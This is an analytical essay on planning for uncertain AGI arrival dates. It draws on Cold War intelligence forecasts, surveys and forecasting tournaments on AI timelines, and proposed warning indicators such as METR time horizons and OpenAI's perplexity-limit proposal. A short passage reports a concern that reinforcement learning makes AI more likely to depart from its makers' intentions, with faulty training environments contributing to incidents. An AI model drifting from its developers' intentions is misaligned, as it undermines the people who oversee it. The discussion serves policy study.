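The rest is about payoffs. Horowitz and Kahn think even a transformative invention spreads slowly and benefits many countries. Alessandro Volta built the first battery in 1799, but most homes did not have power outlets until more than a century later, and no inventor or country captured the whole market for electricity. Nicolaus Otto, a German, developed the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the American company Ford became an early leader in cars because of its production methods, not its engines.

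If the assumed payoffs are right, adoption would be better whether AGI arrives early or late, because a government that had never learned to use ordinary AI could not make much use of AGI. Stokes's point that a country must convert AGI into wealth and power supports this. The weakness of comparing AI with electricity and engines is that those technologies did not do the research that improved them. If AI does, and the feedback outweighs diminishing returns, a leader could move ahead much faster than Ford or any electrical company did.

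Leopold Aschenbrenner disagrees with Horowitz and Kahn about both timing and payoffs, since he thinks AGI could come by 2027 and that falling behind would mean military defeat. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, disagree with them mainly about payoffs. They don't predict that AGI will arrive early, but they think being unprepared would be very damaging. They point out that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned a president's plans, although officials could see many of the underlying trends. They want officials, whether optimistic or doubtful about AI, to prepare now for events that could occur this decade.

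Google DeepMind takes a similar position on safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a wide range of timelines as plausible, including some in which AI matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks before 2030. It concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures they could put into use if AGI came early. A laboratory could reasonably prepare such measures even if it thought a later date more likely.

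*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) compares what could happen if each strategy proved wrong. A mistaken sprint could waste hundreds of billions of dollars and delay or end programs for a new fighter aircraft and attack submarine. Mistaken skepticism could force the United States to spend more to catch up than it would have spent on either of the other strategies. Webster prefers the marathon because it would let the government speed up or slow down as events required.

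The marathon is a good hedge only if the government can speed up in time. Large data centers take up to two years to build, so a switch to sprinting would come too late if AGI arrived within a year. Webster suggests preparing a site for an enormous AGI data center, which would make the marathon more like the mixture in the worked example. A marathon without this preparation is closer to the long-term program, which scores 2 if AGI comes early.

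The conflict between research and adoption may be smaller than it seems. Horowitz and Kahn accept that investment in chips, electricity and research helps with both. The federal government also pays for only a small part of American AI. Webster estimates that it spent $3.3 billion on AI research in fiscal 2025, about 3 percent of the $109 billion that private investors put into AI in 2024. Moving a billion dollars from research to adoption would hardly change when American companies reached AGI, but it could change how well government agencies used AI. Adoption may therefore be the better use of that money whether AGI arrives early or late, although decisions about chips or power plants affect the frontier far more.

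### Choosing without agreed probabilities

RAND developed robust decision making for cases of "deep uncertainty", in which the people involved do not know or cannot agree on how actions, consequences and probabilities are related (RAND, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, 2025). *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how analysts start with proposed plans and use computer models to see how each would perform in many plausible futures. A conventional analyst instead estimates the most likely future and looks for the best plan for it.

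The analyst looks for the conditions under which each plan fails, changes the plan to reduce those failures, and shows officials what they would give up in exchange. The revised plan often has steps that officials can change as events unfold. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to the mix of munitions the American military should buy. RAND also uses it to plan water supplies and coastal protection.

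In the worked example, officials can compare the programs against a minimum score instead of estimating the probability of each arrival date. Suppose they want a score of at least 6 whenever AGI arrives. The near-term program falls short if AGI arrives late, and the long-term program falls short if AGI arrives early, but the mixture meets the goal in both cases. If the minimum were 7, all three would fall short in at least one case, and officials would have to design a better option or accept a lower goal.

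They could also compare regrets, meaning how far each option falls short of the best one for a given date. The near-term program's largest regret is 5, the long-term program's is 8 and the mixture's is 3. An official who wanted to minimize the largest regret would choose the mixture without estimating when AGI would arrive.

Several proposals for AI policy work in roughly this way. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course its development takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare AGI with a war over Taiwan, which the Pentagon prepares for even though planners disagree about its likelihood. Sullivan and Feldman use probabilities more directly. They would choose the most likely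 of their eight worlds as a base case, then hedge against the most dangerous by asking which policies work in several worlds and which the government could reverse.

The method becomes less helpful when early arrival would be catastrophic. Multiplying the early scores in the example by ten gives the near-term program 100, the mixture 70 and the long-term program 20. The near-term program now has the smallest maximum regret, at 5, compared with 30 for the mixture and 80 for the long-term program. An official who followed this rule would choose the near-term program even if the chance of early arrival were one in a thousand, and would almost certainly end up with a score of 3 instead of 8. Marshall complained about this kind of spending on unlikely dangers in 1972.

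To avoid that mistake, the official has to estimate the probability of early arrival after all. With the larger scores, the long-term program is best if that probability is below about 3 percent, the mixture is best between 3 and 10 percent, and the near-term program is best above 10 percent. A rough estimate is enough, but the official has to judge whether a small probability is small enough to ignore. Choosing which futures to test requires a similar judgment, since an analyst who leaves out arrival next year as implausible has already made a forecast.

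Even when a plan can be changed, officials need time to change it. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they discuss would not be ready in time to help. If early arrival settled the competition permanently, officials would have no later chance to correct the plan.

Governments can sometimes choose the mistake that is easier to undo. A government that prepares for AGI too early can usually cut the program later, but one that prepares too late may not get another chance. Export controls are a harder case because both mistakes could be permanent. If the United States sold China the chips it needed to reach AGI first, the United States could not reverse the result. But if strict controls led China to build a strong chip industry, lifting them would not undo that.

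## Using forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Some decisions require a probability that AGI will arrive early, which officials usually have to get from a forecast. Governments have relied on similar forecasts before. In the early Cold War, American officials tried to predict when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb, and then when it would have enough bombs to cripple the United States. Declassified papers show how analysts reached those dates and how planners used them.

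### The first Soviet atomic bomb

On 1 July 1949 a committee of American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and could have it in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, eight weeks after the estimate.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the estimate back to October 1946, when analysts gave a range of 1950 to 1953 and warned that such projections were educated guesswork. In December 1947 they doubted a bomb was possible before 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on the two dates they repeated a year later. Steury writes that over the three years the projections became "more precise but less accurate". The early end of the 1946 range was about four months too late, and the "most probable" date from 1948 was almost four years too late.

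The analysts had good evidence of faster progress. A chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making 30 tons of distilled calcium a month for the Soviet Union, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Pure calcium can separate uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons could have yielded up to 60 tons of uranium. The analysts saw that the shipments pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but dismissed the idea because prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had too little uranium to supply them. They also based their timetable on the American wartime project, without accounting for what Soviet scientists gained from spies, captured Germans and knowing that a bomb would work.

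The estimate predicted too late a date even though it was meant to be cautious. According to a covering memorandum from the State Department, the military planners who used these estimates prioritized safety, so the committee assumed that Soviet scientists would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. After the test, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) concluded that at least one Soviet production reactor must have been running since about October 1948, nine months before the July estimate.

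The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only a "few months" (Burr 2009), which is roughly true if one counts from mid-1950. Senators counted from mid-1953, and one called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Because the estimate gave two dates and no probabilities, each side could choose the date that suited its case. If the committee had put the chance of a test before mid-1950 at, say, 5 percent, Congress would have had a definite forecast to judge.

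The old forecast also made the first evidence of the test harder to believe. Northrup and Rock write that when a Washington center received the first radioactive readings over the Labor Day weekend of 1949, a chart left there from Friday's intelligence briefing still gave 1953 as the most likely year for the first Soviet bomb. Bomb debris therefore seemed improbable, but the staff kept measuring and ordered more flights.

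### 1954 as the year of greatest danger

Northrup and Rock also mention a director of intelligence who complained that the December 1947 estimate would give its readers a false sense of security and weaken their incentive to act. They comment that it is not the job of intelligence to provide such an incentive. But in April 1950, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* used a date to provide one. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later wrote that the paper was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind" of top officials into supporting a large military build-up.

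The paper predicted that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 atomic bombs by mid-1950, 70 to 135 by mid-1953 and 200 by mid-1954. For planning purposes, the National Security Council assumed that 40 to 60 percent of the bombs sent would reach their targets. At that rate, 200 bombs would mean about 100 hits, so the paper called the date when the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs a "critical date".

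The choice of 1954 thus depended on a production forecast, a guess about accuracy and a judgment about how many hits the country could bear, none of which concerned whether Soviet leaders wanted to attack. If only 30 percent of the bombs had been likely to reach their targets, the Soviet Union would have needed about 330, and the critical date would have been later.

According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the CIA had thought that even 200 bombs would not necessarily lead the Soviet Union to attack. NSC 68 ignored this view, and the CIA abandoned it under pressure two months later. A new estimate in November 1950 raised the projected 1954 stockpile to 245 bombs but put the peak of Soviet strength relative to the West in about 1952. The actual Soviet arsenal was far smaller. Burr reports that it contained only a handful of deliverable weapons at the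 end of 1951 and that production in quantity began in 1953.

Naming a year let American planners turn a general fear into a schedule. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1953-1954* (Watson, 1998) reports that the Joint Chiefs compared American programs with the forces they thought the country would need by 1954 or 1955. President Truman's last budget would have expanded the Air Force from 98 wings to 133 by July 1954. The date does not fully explain the build-up, which became rapid only after war broke out in Korea in June 1950.

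The schedule was also expensive. Spending was due to peak in 1954 and 1955, just as federal tax revenue was due to fall, and the budget that President Eisenhower inherited had a deficit of $9.9 billion.

### Eisenhower's alternative

In April 1953 the National Security Council approved a new policy, NSC 149/2, which replaced the target dates with a "floating" D-day. By Watson's figures, the old plans required about $45 billion a year for three years and $40 billion a year after that. The new program would cost $43.2 billion, $40 billion and $35 billion in its first three years, then $33 billion a year. This would save almost $17 billion, or about 12 percent, over the first three years.

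Eisenhower (1953) explained the change to the public in May, in his *Radio Address to the American People on the National Security*. He said that the danger belonged to an age rather than an instant, and that the country needed a defense it could bear "for a long and indefinite period of time" and could not gear all its plans to "a D-day of desperate danger". The National Security Council (1953) confirmed in October that its policy set no fixed date for readiness.

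Money was a large part of the motive for removing the date. The date had helped justify larger forces, and smaller ones were easier to justify without it. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* describes a meeting on 30 April at which Eisenhower read NSC 149/2 to congressional leaders and spoke of cutting Truman's budget by $8.4 billion. Senator Robert Taft complained that the new plan would still spend as much as the old one.

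Eisenhower's government still made forecasts. Its October policy judged a deliberate Soviet attack unlikely through mid-1955 and called for intelligence that could forecast foreign developments. But Eisenhower rejected tying the whole program to one forecast. The absence of a Soviet attack in 1954 does not prove him right, because the earlier build-up may have helped to deter one.

A steady effort works only if the level a country can sustain is high enough. Suppose a government has 100 units of readiness to spread over ten years. It can maintain 10 units every year, or 20 units in each of the three years around an expected date and about 6 in each of the other seven. If a crisis requires 8 units, the steady plan works in all ten years and the concentrated plan in only three. If it requires 15, the steady plan never works, while the concentrated plan still works in those three years. Whether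 Eisenhower's approach suits AGI therefore depends on both how much readiness its arrival would require and how uncertain the date is.

### The missile gap

The 1949 estimate was too late, but the next famous error was to predict too early a date. From 1954 to early 1957, according to Garthoff, American intelligence expected the first operational Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. After the Soviet Union tested such a missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, analysts changed the date to 1958 or 1959. In December 1957 they predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 missiles by mid-1961, but in 1961 it had four.

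Sputnik was evidence of Soviet ability, but analysts replaced a good forecast with a bad one because they assumed a country able to build a missile would immediately build hundreds. Institutional interests may also have influenced the figures. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, consistently made the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy made lower and more accurate ones.

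### 2027 and Taiwan

Planners now use 2027 much as their predecessors used 1954. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a Senate committee that the Chinese threat to Taiwan could become manifest "in the next six years". In February 2023 William Burns, the CIA director, said that Xi Jinping had ordered China's armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027. Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in that year or any other.

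The date has been useful for setting deadlines. The US Navy's 2024 *Navigation Plan* set 2027 as the deadline for the Navy to be ready for a possible war with China and to have 80 percent of its ships, submarines and aircraft prepared to deploy at short notice. A commander can use a deadline like this to clear a repair backlog.

The 2027 date is less suitable for choosing what to build. Planning around it would give no weight to a submarine that enters service in 2032, even though China's forces will probably be stronger by then. Officials may also relax if 2027 passes peacefully. A peaceful year would not show that Burns was wrong, because he described when China's forces were supposed to be ready, not when they would attack.

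### How forecasts of AI have fared

Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts have run the largest surveys of AI researchers, with 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Each survey asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of this by about 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Nearly all of the change came between the last two surveys, around the time that ChatGPT appeared.

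The surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. In 2023 the 50 percent date for this similar-sounding question was 2116, 69 years later than the date for outperforming humans at every task. The difference in wording changed the date more than all the progress between the surveys did. The 50 percent dates also don't show how widely opinion was spread. The 2023 respondents collectively gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027.

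Those questions have not been resolved, but forecasts about narrower tasks have. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on several benchmarks. They expected the best model to solve 12.7 percent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. The best model solved 50.3 percent, roughly what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, they predicted 57.1 percent and the result was 67.5 percent. But progress was slower than they expected on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate interference.

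In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. In 2025 the institute examined the near-term results. Four questions concerned AI, three about benchmarks and one about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred a 9.7 percent probability, and experts 24.6 percent.

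The forecasts were furthest off on the Olympiad. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold medal by 2025, with a median date of 2035. Experts gave it 8.6 percent, with a median date of 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the institute found no significant difference between the groups across all the resolved questions.

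Four questions about the same technology are closer to one test than to four, because a single surprise about the speed of AI progress could make the forecasts wrong on all of them. AI may also do well on benchmarks before it can do real work. The results are still a good reason not to treat forecasters' caution as a safe assumption.

People who expected fast progress have made mistakes too. The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Moving every forecast a few years earlier would have corrected the tournament's errors but made the error in *AI 2027* worse.

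### Current forecasts

Forecasts changed quickly during 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In three months, the median estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the expected wait fell from almost four years to a little over two. In its next update, the group shortened its timelines only slightly but became somewhat more confident after improving its model and evidence.

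Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, made a much larger change. All the contributors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress substantially. Previously, even the contributor with the shortest timeline had given this at most a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The main evidence was an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, and outsiders can rarely check such evidence.

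The same month, Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. If both groups were responding to the same events, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

Ege Erdil, who doubts that software alone could sustain an intelligence explosion, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median forecast for full automation.

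| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a major slowdown | At most an even chance before 2029 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 | – |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | 2031 |
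| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | – |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 | – |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 50% by 2047 | 50% by 2060 |

Each row describes a slightly different event. AI could replace the best AI researchers years before robots could replace plumbers, so a forecast of 2027 for the first event is compatible with one of 2040 for full automation. The second and fourth rows are a fairer comparison, and they show a real disagreement. The AI Futures Project gives a chance of 35 to 65 percent before 2028, while Erdil gives about 20 percent for a period that ends a year later.

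### Turning forecasts into a range

An assessor should begin by writing down a definition of arrival based on the event that matters for the decision. For a plan to retrain workers, that event might be AI becoming able to do most office jobs more cheaply than people. A forecast of when AI will be able to do the work of AI researchers is only indirect evidence of when that will happen.

The next step is to state a range of dates with probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 60 percent chance by the end of 2028 and 95 percent by 2040, while another gives the same event 20 percent and 50 percent. An assessor who trusts them equally gets 40 percent by the end of 2028 and about 72 percent by 2040, which leaves more than a quarter of the probability after 2040.

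Averaging the central dates of 2028 and 2040 would instead give 2034, which would leave out both the large chance that AGI arrives within about two years and the substantial chance that it takes more than thirteen. In the earlier example of near-term and long-term programs, the break-even probabilities were about 23 and 54 percent. The first forecaster would therefore choose the near-term program, the second would choose the long-term program, and the assessor would choose the mixture.

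The assessor should then test each finding against the earliest and latest arrival dates in the range. The American lead in compute, for instance, is more secure if AGI arrives in 2028 than in 2045, and the assessor should report that difference. If a finding holds for both dates, the assessor can give it to officials without tying it to an arrival date.

Finally, the assessor should record every revision, with the old probability, the new one and the evidence that justified the change. Such a record would have shown that analysts settled on 1953 for the Soviet bomb despite the shipments from Bitterfeld. It would also have shown how much they changed their forecasts of Soviet missiles after Sputnik, and on what assumption.

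The record can also reveal bias. Under the Bayesian methods that Marshall recommended, forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 40 percent, but expects to say 60 percent next year, should say 60 percent today. Several revisions in the same direction could be bad luck, but they might also mean the forecaster is reacting too slowly.

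Recording only a median date can mislead. Garthoff notes that American analysts in the early Cold War usually placed the worst case one and a half to two years ahead, and that it stayed that far ahead as the years passed. Those forecasts were probably wrong, but a forecaster can be right to move a median date back every year. If AGI had a 10 percent chance of arriving in each year that it had not yet arrived, the median would always be between six and seven years away. An assessor can distinguish a failed forecast from a correct one by recording the probability for each period and checking how often such predictions come true.

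### Whether to name a date at all

Bracken defends making estimates, even though many have been embarrassingly wrong. He writes that the usual problem in large organizations is that nobody has made one. He calls a wrong estimate a failure of methodology and a missing one a failure of imagination. His example is Herman Kahn of the Hudson Institute, who told a Pentagon audience in the 1970s that his staff were the world's experts on ending a nuclear war. Kahn had assigned two junior people to the subject for a couple of days, which he said was more thought than the entire Department of Defense had given it.

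A wrong estimate can at least be corrected, because someone can examine its assumptions, whereas an office that has never estimated a date has nothing to check. The analysts of 1949, for example, had written down their figures for Soviet uranium, and a skeptical reader could have compared them with the calcium shipments.

But the same case shows that an organization can repeat an estimate instead of doing the work that Bracken wants an estimate to encourage. Steury found that none of the roughly 80 estimates the responsible CIA office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet atomic bomb. Burr reports that the office repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it, but Steury dates the last repetition to 24 August.

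Once a budget, a weapons program or a public campaign depends on a published date, people also have reasons to defend it that have nothing to do with the evidence. *AI 2027* kept its title while its creators' forecasts moved later and then earlier again, so readers who knew only the title would have missed both changes.

A forecast of when AGI will arrive may also affect when it arrives. Garthoff criticizes American analysts for treating Soviet plans as fixed, when those plans were partly a reaction to American policy, which depended on the analysts' estimates. Similarly, if Washington announced that it expected AGI in 2027, Beijing might hurry its own program or prepare to sabotage the American one. The AI Futures Project makes its forecast conditional on no major slowdown, so a government that believed the forecast could make it wrong by causing one.

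These dangers are reasons to be careful about publishing a single date, but they do not justify giving no estimate. Planners cannot write a contract for delivery "between 2027 and some time after 2040", so if they are given only a range, they will pick a year from it themselves. It is safer for the assessor to state planning dates openly, say how likely AGI is to arrive before each one, and set a date when the estimate expires unless renewed. If the mid-1953 estimate had had an expiry date, someone would have had to review the evidence before putting it back on the chart.

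## Choosing warning signs and allowing time to respond

Officials who distrust forecasts can agree in advance on indicators, which are measurable signs that an expected change is near, and act when they appear. With good indicators, they don't have to predict whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2045. Agreeing in advance matters as much as the indicator itself. Before the first Soviet atomic test, American analysts knew about the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld but explained them away. That would have been harder if they had written down beforehand how many tons would make them predict an earlier test.

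### How much warning is enough

Warning time is the interval between an indicator's signal and the event it signals. It has to be at least as long as the time needed to detect the signal, decide what to do and carry out the response.

Suppose an indicator gives nine months' warning, detection takes one month and a decision takes two. A four-month response, such as tightening network security at AI laboratories, would be finished after seven months, with two to spare. A 24-month response, such as building a new power supply or a highly secure data center, would take 27 months in total and finish 18 months late. Even if detection and the decision took no time, the government would have to start that project at least 15 months before the signal. Officials therefore can't wait for the indicator, and they need a probability of early arrival to judge whether starting is worth the risk.

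Officials can risk less money by splitting the project. If choosing a site, getting permits and arranging a grid connection took 18 of the 24 months, the government could do that work now and start building only after the signal. The remaining six months of construction would just fit into the time left. Officials can also make the decision faster. If they have already agreed how to respond to a signal, they might need two weeks to confirm the plan instead of two months to make one.

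Faster progress shortens the warning time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. An event twelve months away at the old pace would be about nine months away at 1.3 times that pace, six months at twice the pace and four months at three times. The seven-month total fits only within the nine-month case, so a plan that worked last year may now be too slow.

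### Task length, research speed and computing power

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. This is one of the easiest indicators to understand, and it has a clear trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, puts the original doubling time at four months.

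The measurement is much less precise than the trend suggests. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and the model could already do most of the test's tasks. Suppose officials wanted to know when AI would manage a 160-hour task, about a month's work. If the time horizon doubled every four months, the wait would be about 15 months from a starting point of 12 hours, 20 months from 5.3 hours and only five months from 66 hours. The seven-month response would fit within the first two waits but not the third.

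METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer, so an indicator made up of coding problems may give its signal well before AI can choose a good research direction.

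The share of AI research done by AI is a more direct warning sign of a takeoff, because a takeoff begins when AI does much of that work. But it has no agreed unit. Lines of code exaggerate it, and researchers' estimates of the time they save are subjective. The overall speed of progress is a better measure, though it also rises for other reasons. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, whereas nostalgebraist suspects the company was late in getting the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning.

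An assessor needs separate indicators for the arrival date of AGI and for takeoff speed, because even a correct reading can be evidence about one and not the other. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the METR findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. An explosion requires more capable AI to supply more research labor, that labor to increase total research effort even when chips are scarce, and that effort to produce still more capable AI. Davidson thinks a twofold speedup rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but chips could still become a bottleneck later. One indicator of takeoff speed would be whether progress keeps accelerating at a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips.

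Purchases of computing power give the longest warning, because a company has to order chips and build a data center before it can use the chips. Outsiders can follow the orders through trade records and the data centers through construction work. However, spending has risen quickly for years, and no one can tell from the purchases which of them will lead to AGI.

Advanced models may also need less computing power than outsiders assume. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer. These models included some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, had required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. A government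 still relying on that threshold would have received no reports on most of these models.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), to compare their models and set common limits. They would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models' behavior and had better tools for monitoring it. They would also agree on ways to test models and check one another's safety claims. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called more generally for limits on how smart AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

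OpenAI's figures do suggest some possible thresholds. On its logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At the recent rate of improvement that Cotra and Denain calculated, a developer would get from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months, compared with roughly three years at the rate before 2026. An alarm set at 0.76 would therefore leave too little time for the seven-month response, although at the earlier rate it would have left enough time for a new data center.

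Nobody knows in advance what a model will be able to do at a loss of 0.70. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss values. OpenAI could link mathematical ability to a loss of 0.76 only in hindsight.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and raised three objections to using loss (equivalent to perplexity) as a limit. One is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3, about 0.88 against 0.90, but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

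Kaplan's other objections, reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), concern how companies would react. They could change their training methods to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also push them toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that AI will depart from its makers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with rewards) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

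These two objections are weaker when a threshold serves as an indicator than when it serves as a limit. A developer has little reason to disguise a number or change its training methods if crossing the threshold only leads an assessor to look more closely. That incentive would return if the government promised to respond with inspections or restrictions.

Loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which is a problem in either case. Kaplan notes that a model with a low loss is likely to be capable, but one with a higher loss may also be capable. A sharp fall in loss is therefore a reason for concern, but a steady loss does not rule out a rise in capability. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost identical losses, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

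Pretraining loss is useful as an early warning because a laboratory can measure it before reinforcement learning, when there is no finished model to test. Kaplan agrees that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be. But Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and in different units, so analysts can compare the shapes of their curves but not the levels. This limits the use of loss in net assessment, which has to establish who is ahead.

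### Who can see the signals

Public tests can cover only released models. Charts Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reported that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

If a dangerous capability first appears in a model that a company keeps internal for four months, outsiders may take four months to detect it instead of one. The whole process, including the four-month response, then takes ten months, one month more than the warning time the indicator provides.

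Independent evaluators can sometimes get access to an AI company's internal information. Anthropic, for example, gave METR extensive access for its assessment of AI's effect on research. Anthropic made redactions, which it said were meant to avoid helping other developers, but METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. A similar arrangement could work for indicators, because officials can learn that a model has crossed a threshold without seeing how the company trained it.

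The US government's access to unreleased models depends on a June 2026 executive order, which called for a voluntary framework in which developers would let the government examine their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing. Companies may therefore find it hard to refuse the government access.

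Access thirty days before release still gives little warning, because the decision in the worked example takes twice that long. A developer that finished a model in August and released it in January could wait until December to show it to the government, and one that used the model only for its own research might never have to show it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials have obtained earlier access.

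Chinese laboratories are harder to observe. Anyone can download and test the open-weight models they release, but unless American intelligence has a source inside the company, it can learn about an unreleased model only from indirect traces such as chip imports, electricity use and recruitment. These traces are incomplete because chips that China makes and installs at home never pass through foreign customs, and a Chinese company can rent computing power abroad. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting in 2025 warned that limited transparency could increase the risk of miscalculation between the two countries.

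If detecting a Chinese advance took six months, the four-month response would need a year. The indicators would then be least useful in the case that most worries Washington. Beijing has an easier task because its analysts can read the curves that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. Pachocki acknowledged that publication gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Warning time is itself an asymmetry between the two sides, so the assessor should estimate it separately for each.

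### False alarms, missed signals and gradual change

Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in the next year, and an indicator gives a signal in 80 percent of cases where AGI is about to arrive and 10 percent of cases where it is not. In 100 cases, it would give eight correct signals and nine false alarms, so a signal would be right only 47 percent of the time. If the chance of arrival were 2 percent, a signal would be right about 14 percent of the time. Indicators therefore reduce the need for a forecast but do not remove it, because officials need some prior estimate to interpret a signal.

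Combining two indicators of this quality changes the balance between false alarms and missed signals. In the table, the chance of arrival is still 10 percent, and the two indicators' errors are assumed to be independent.

| When officials act | Arrivals they catch | False alarms when AGI is not near | Signals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator signals | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Either of two signals | 96% | 19% | 36% |
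| Both signal | 64% | 1% | 88% |

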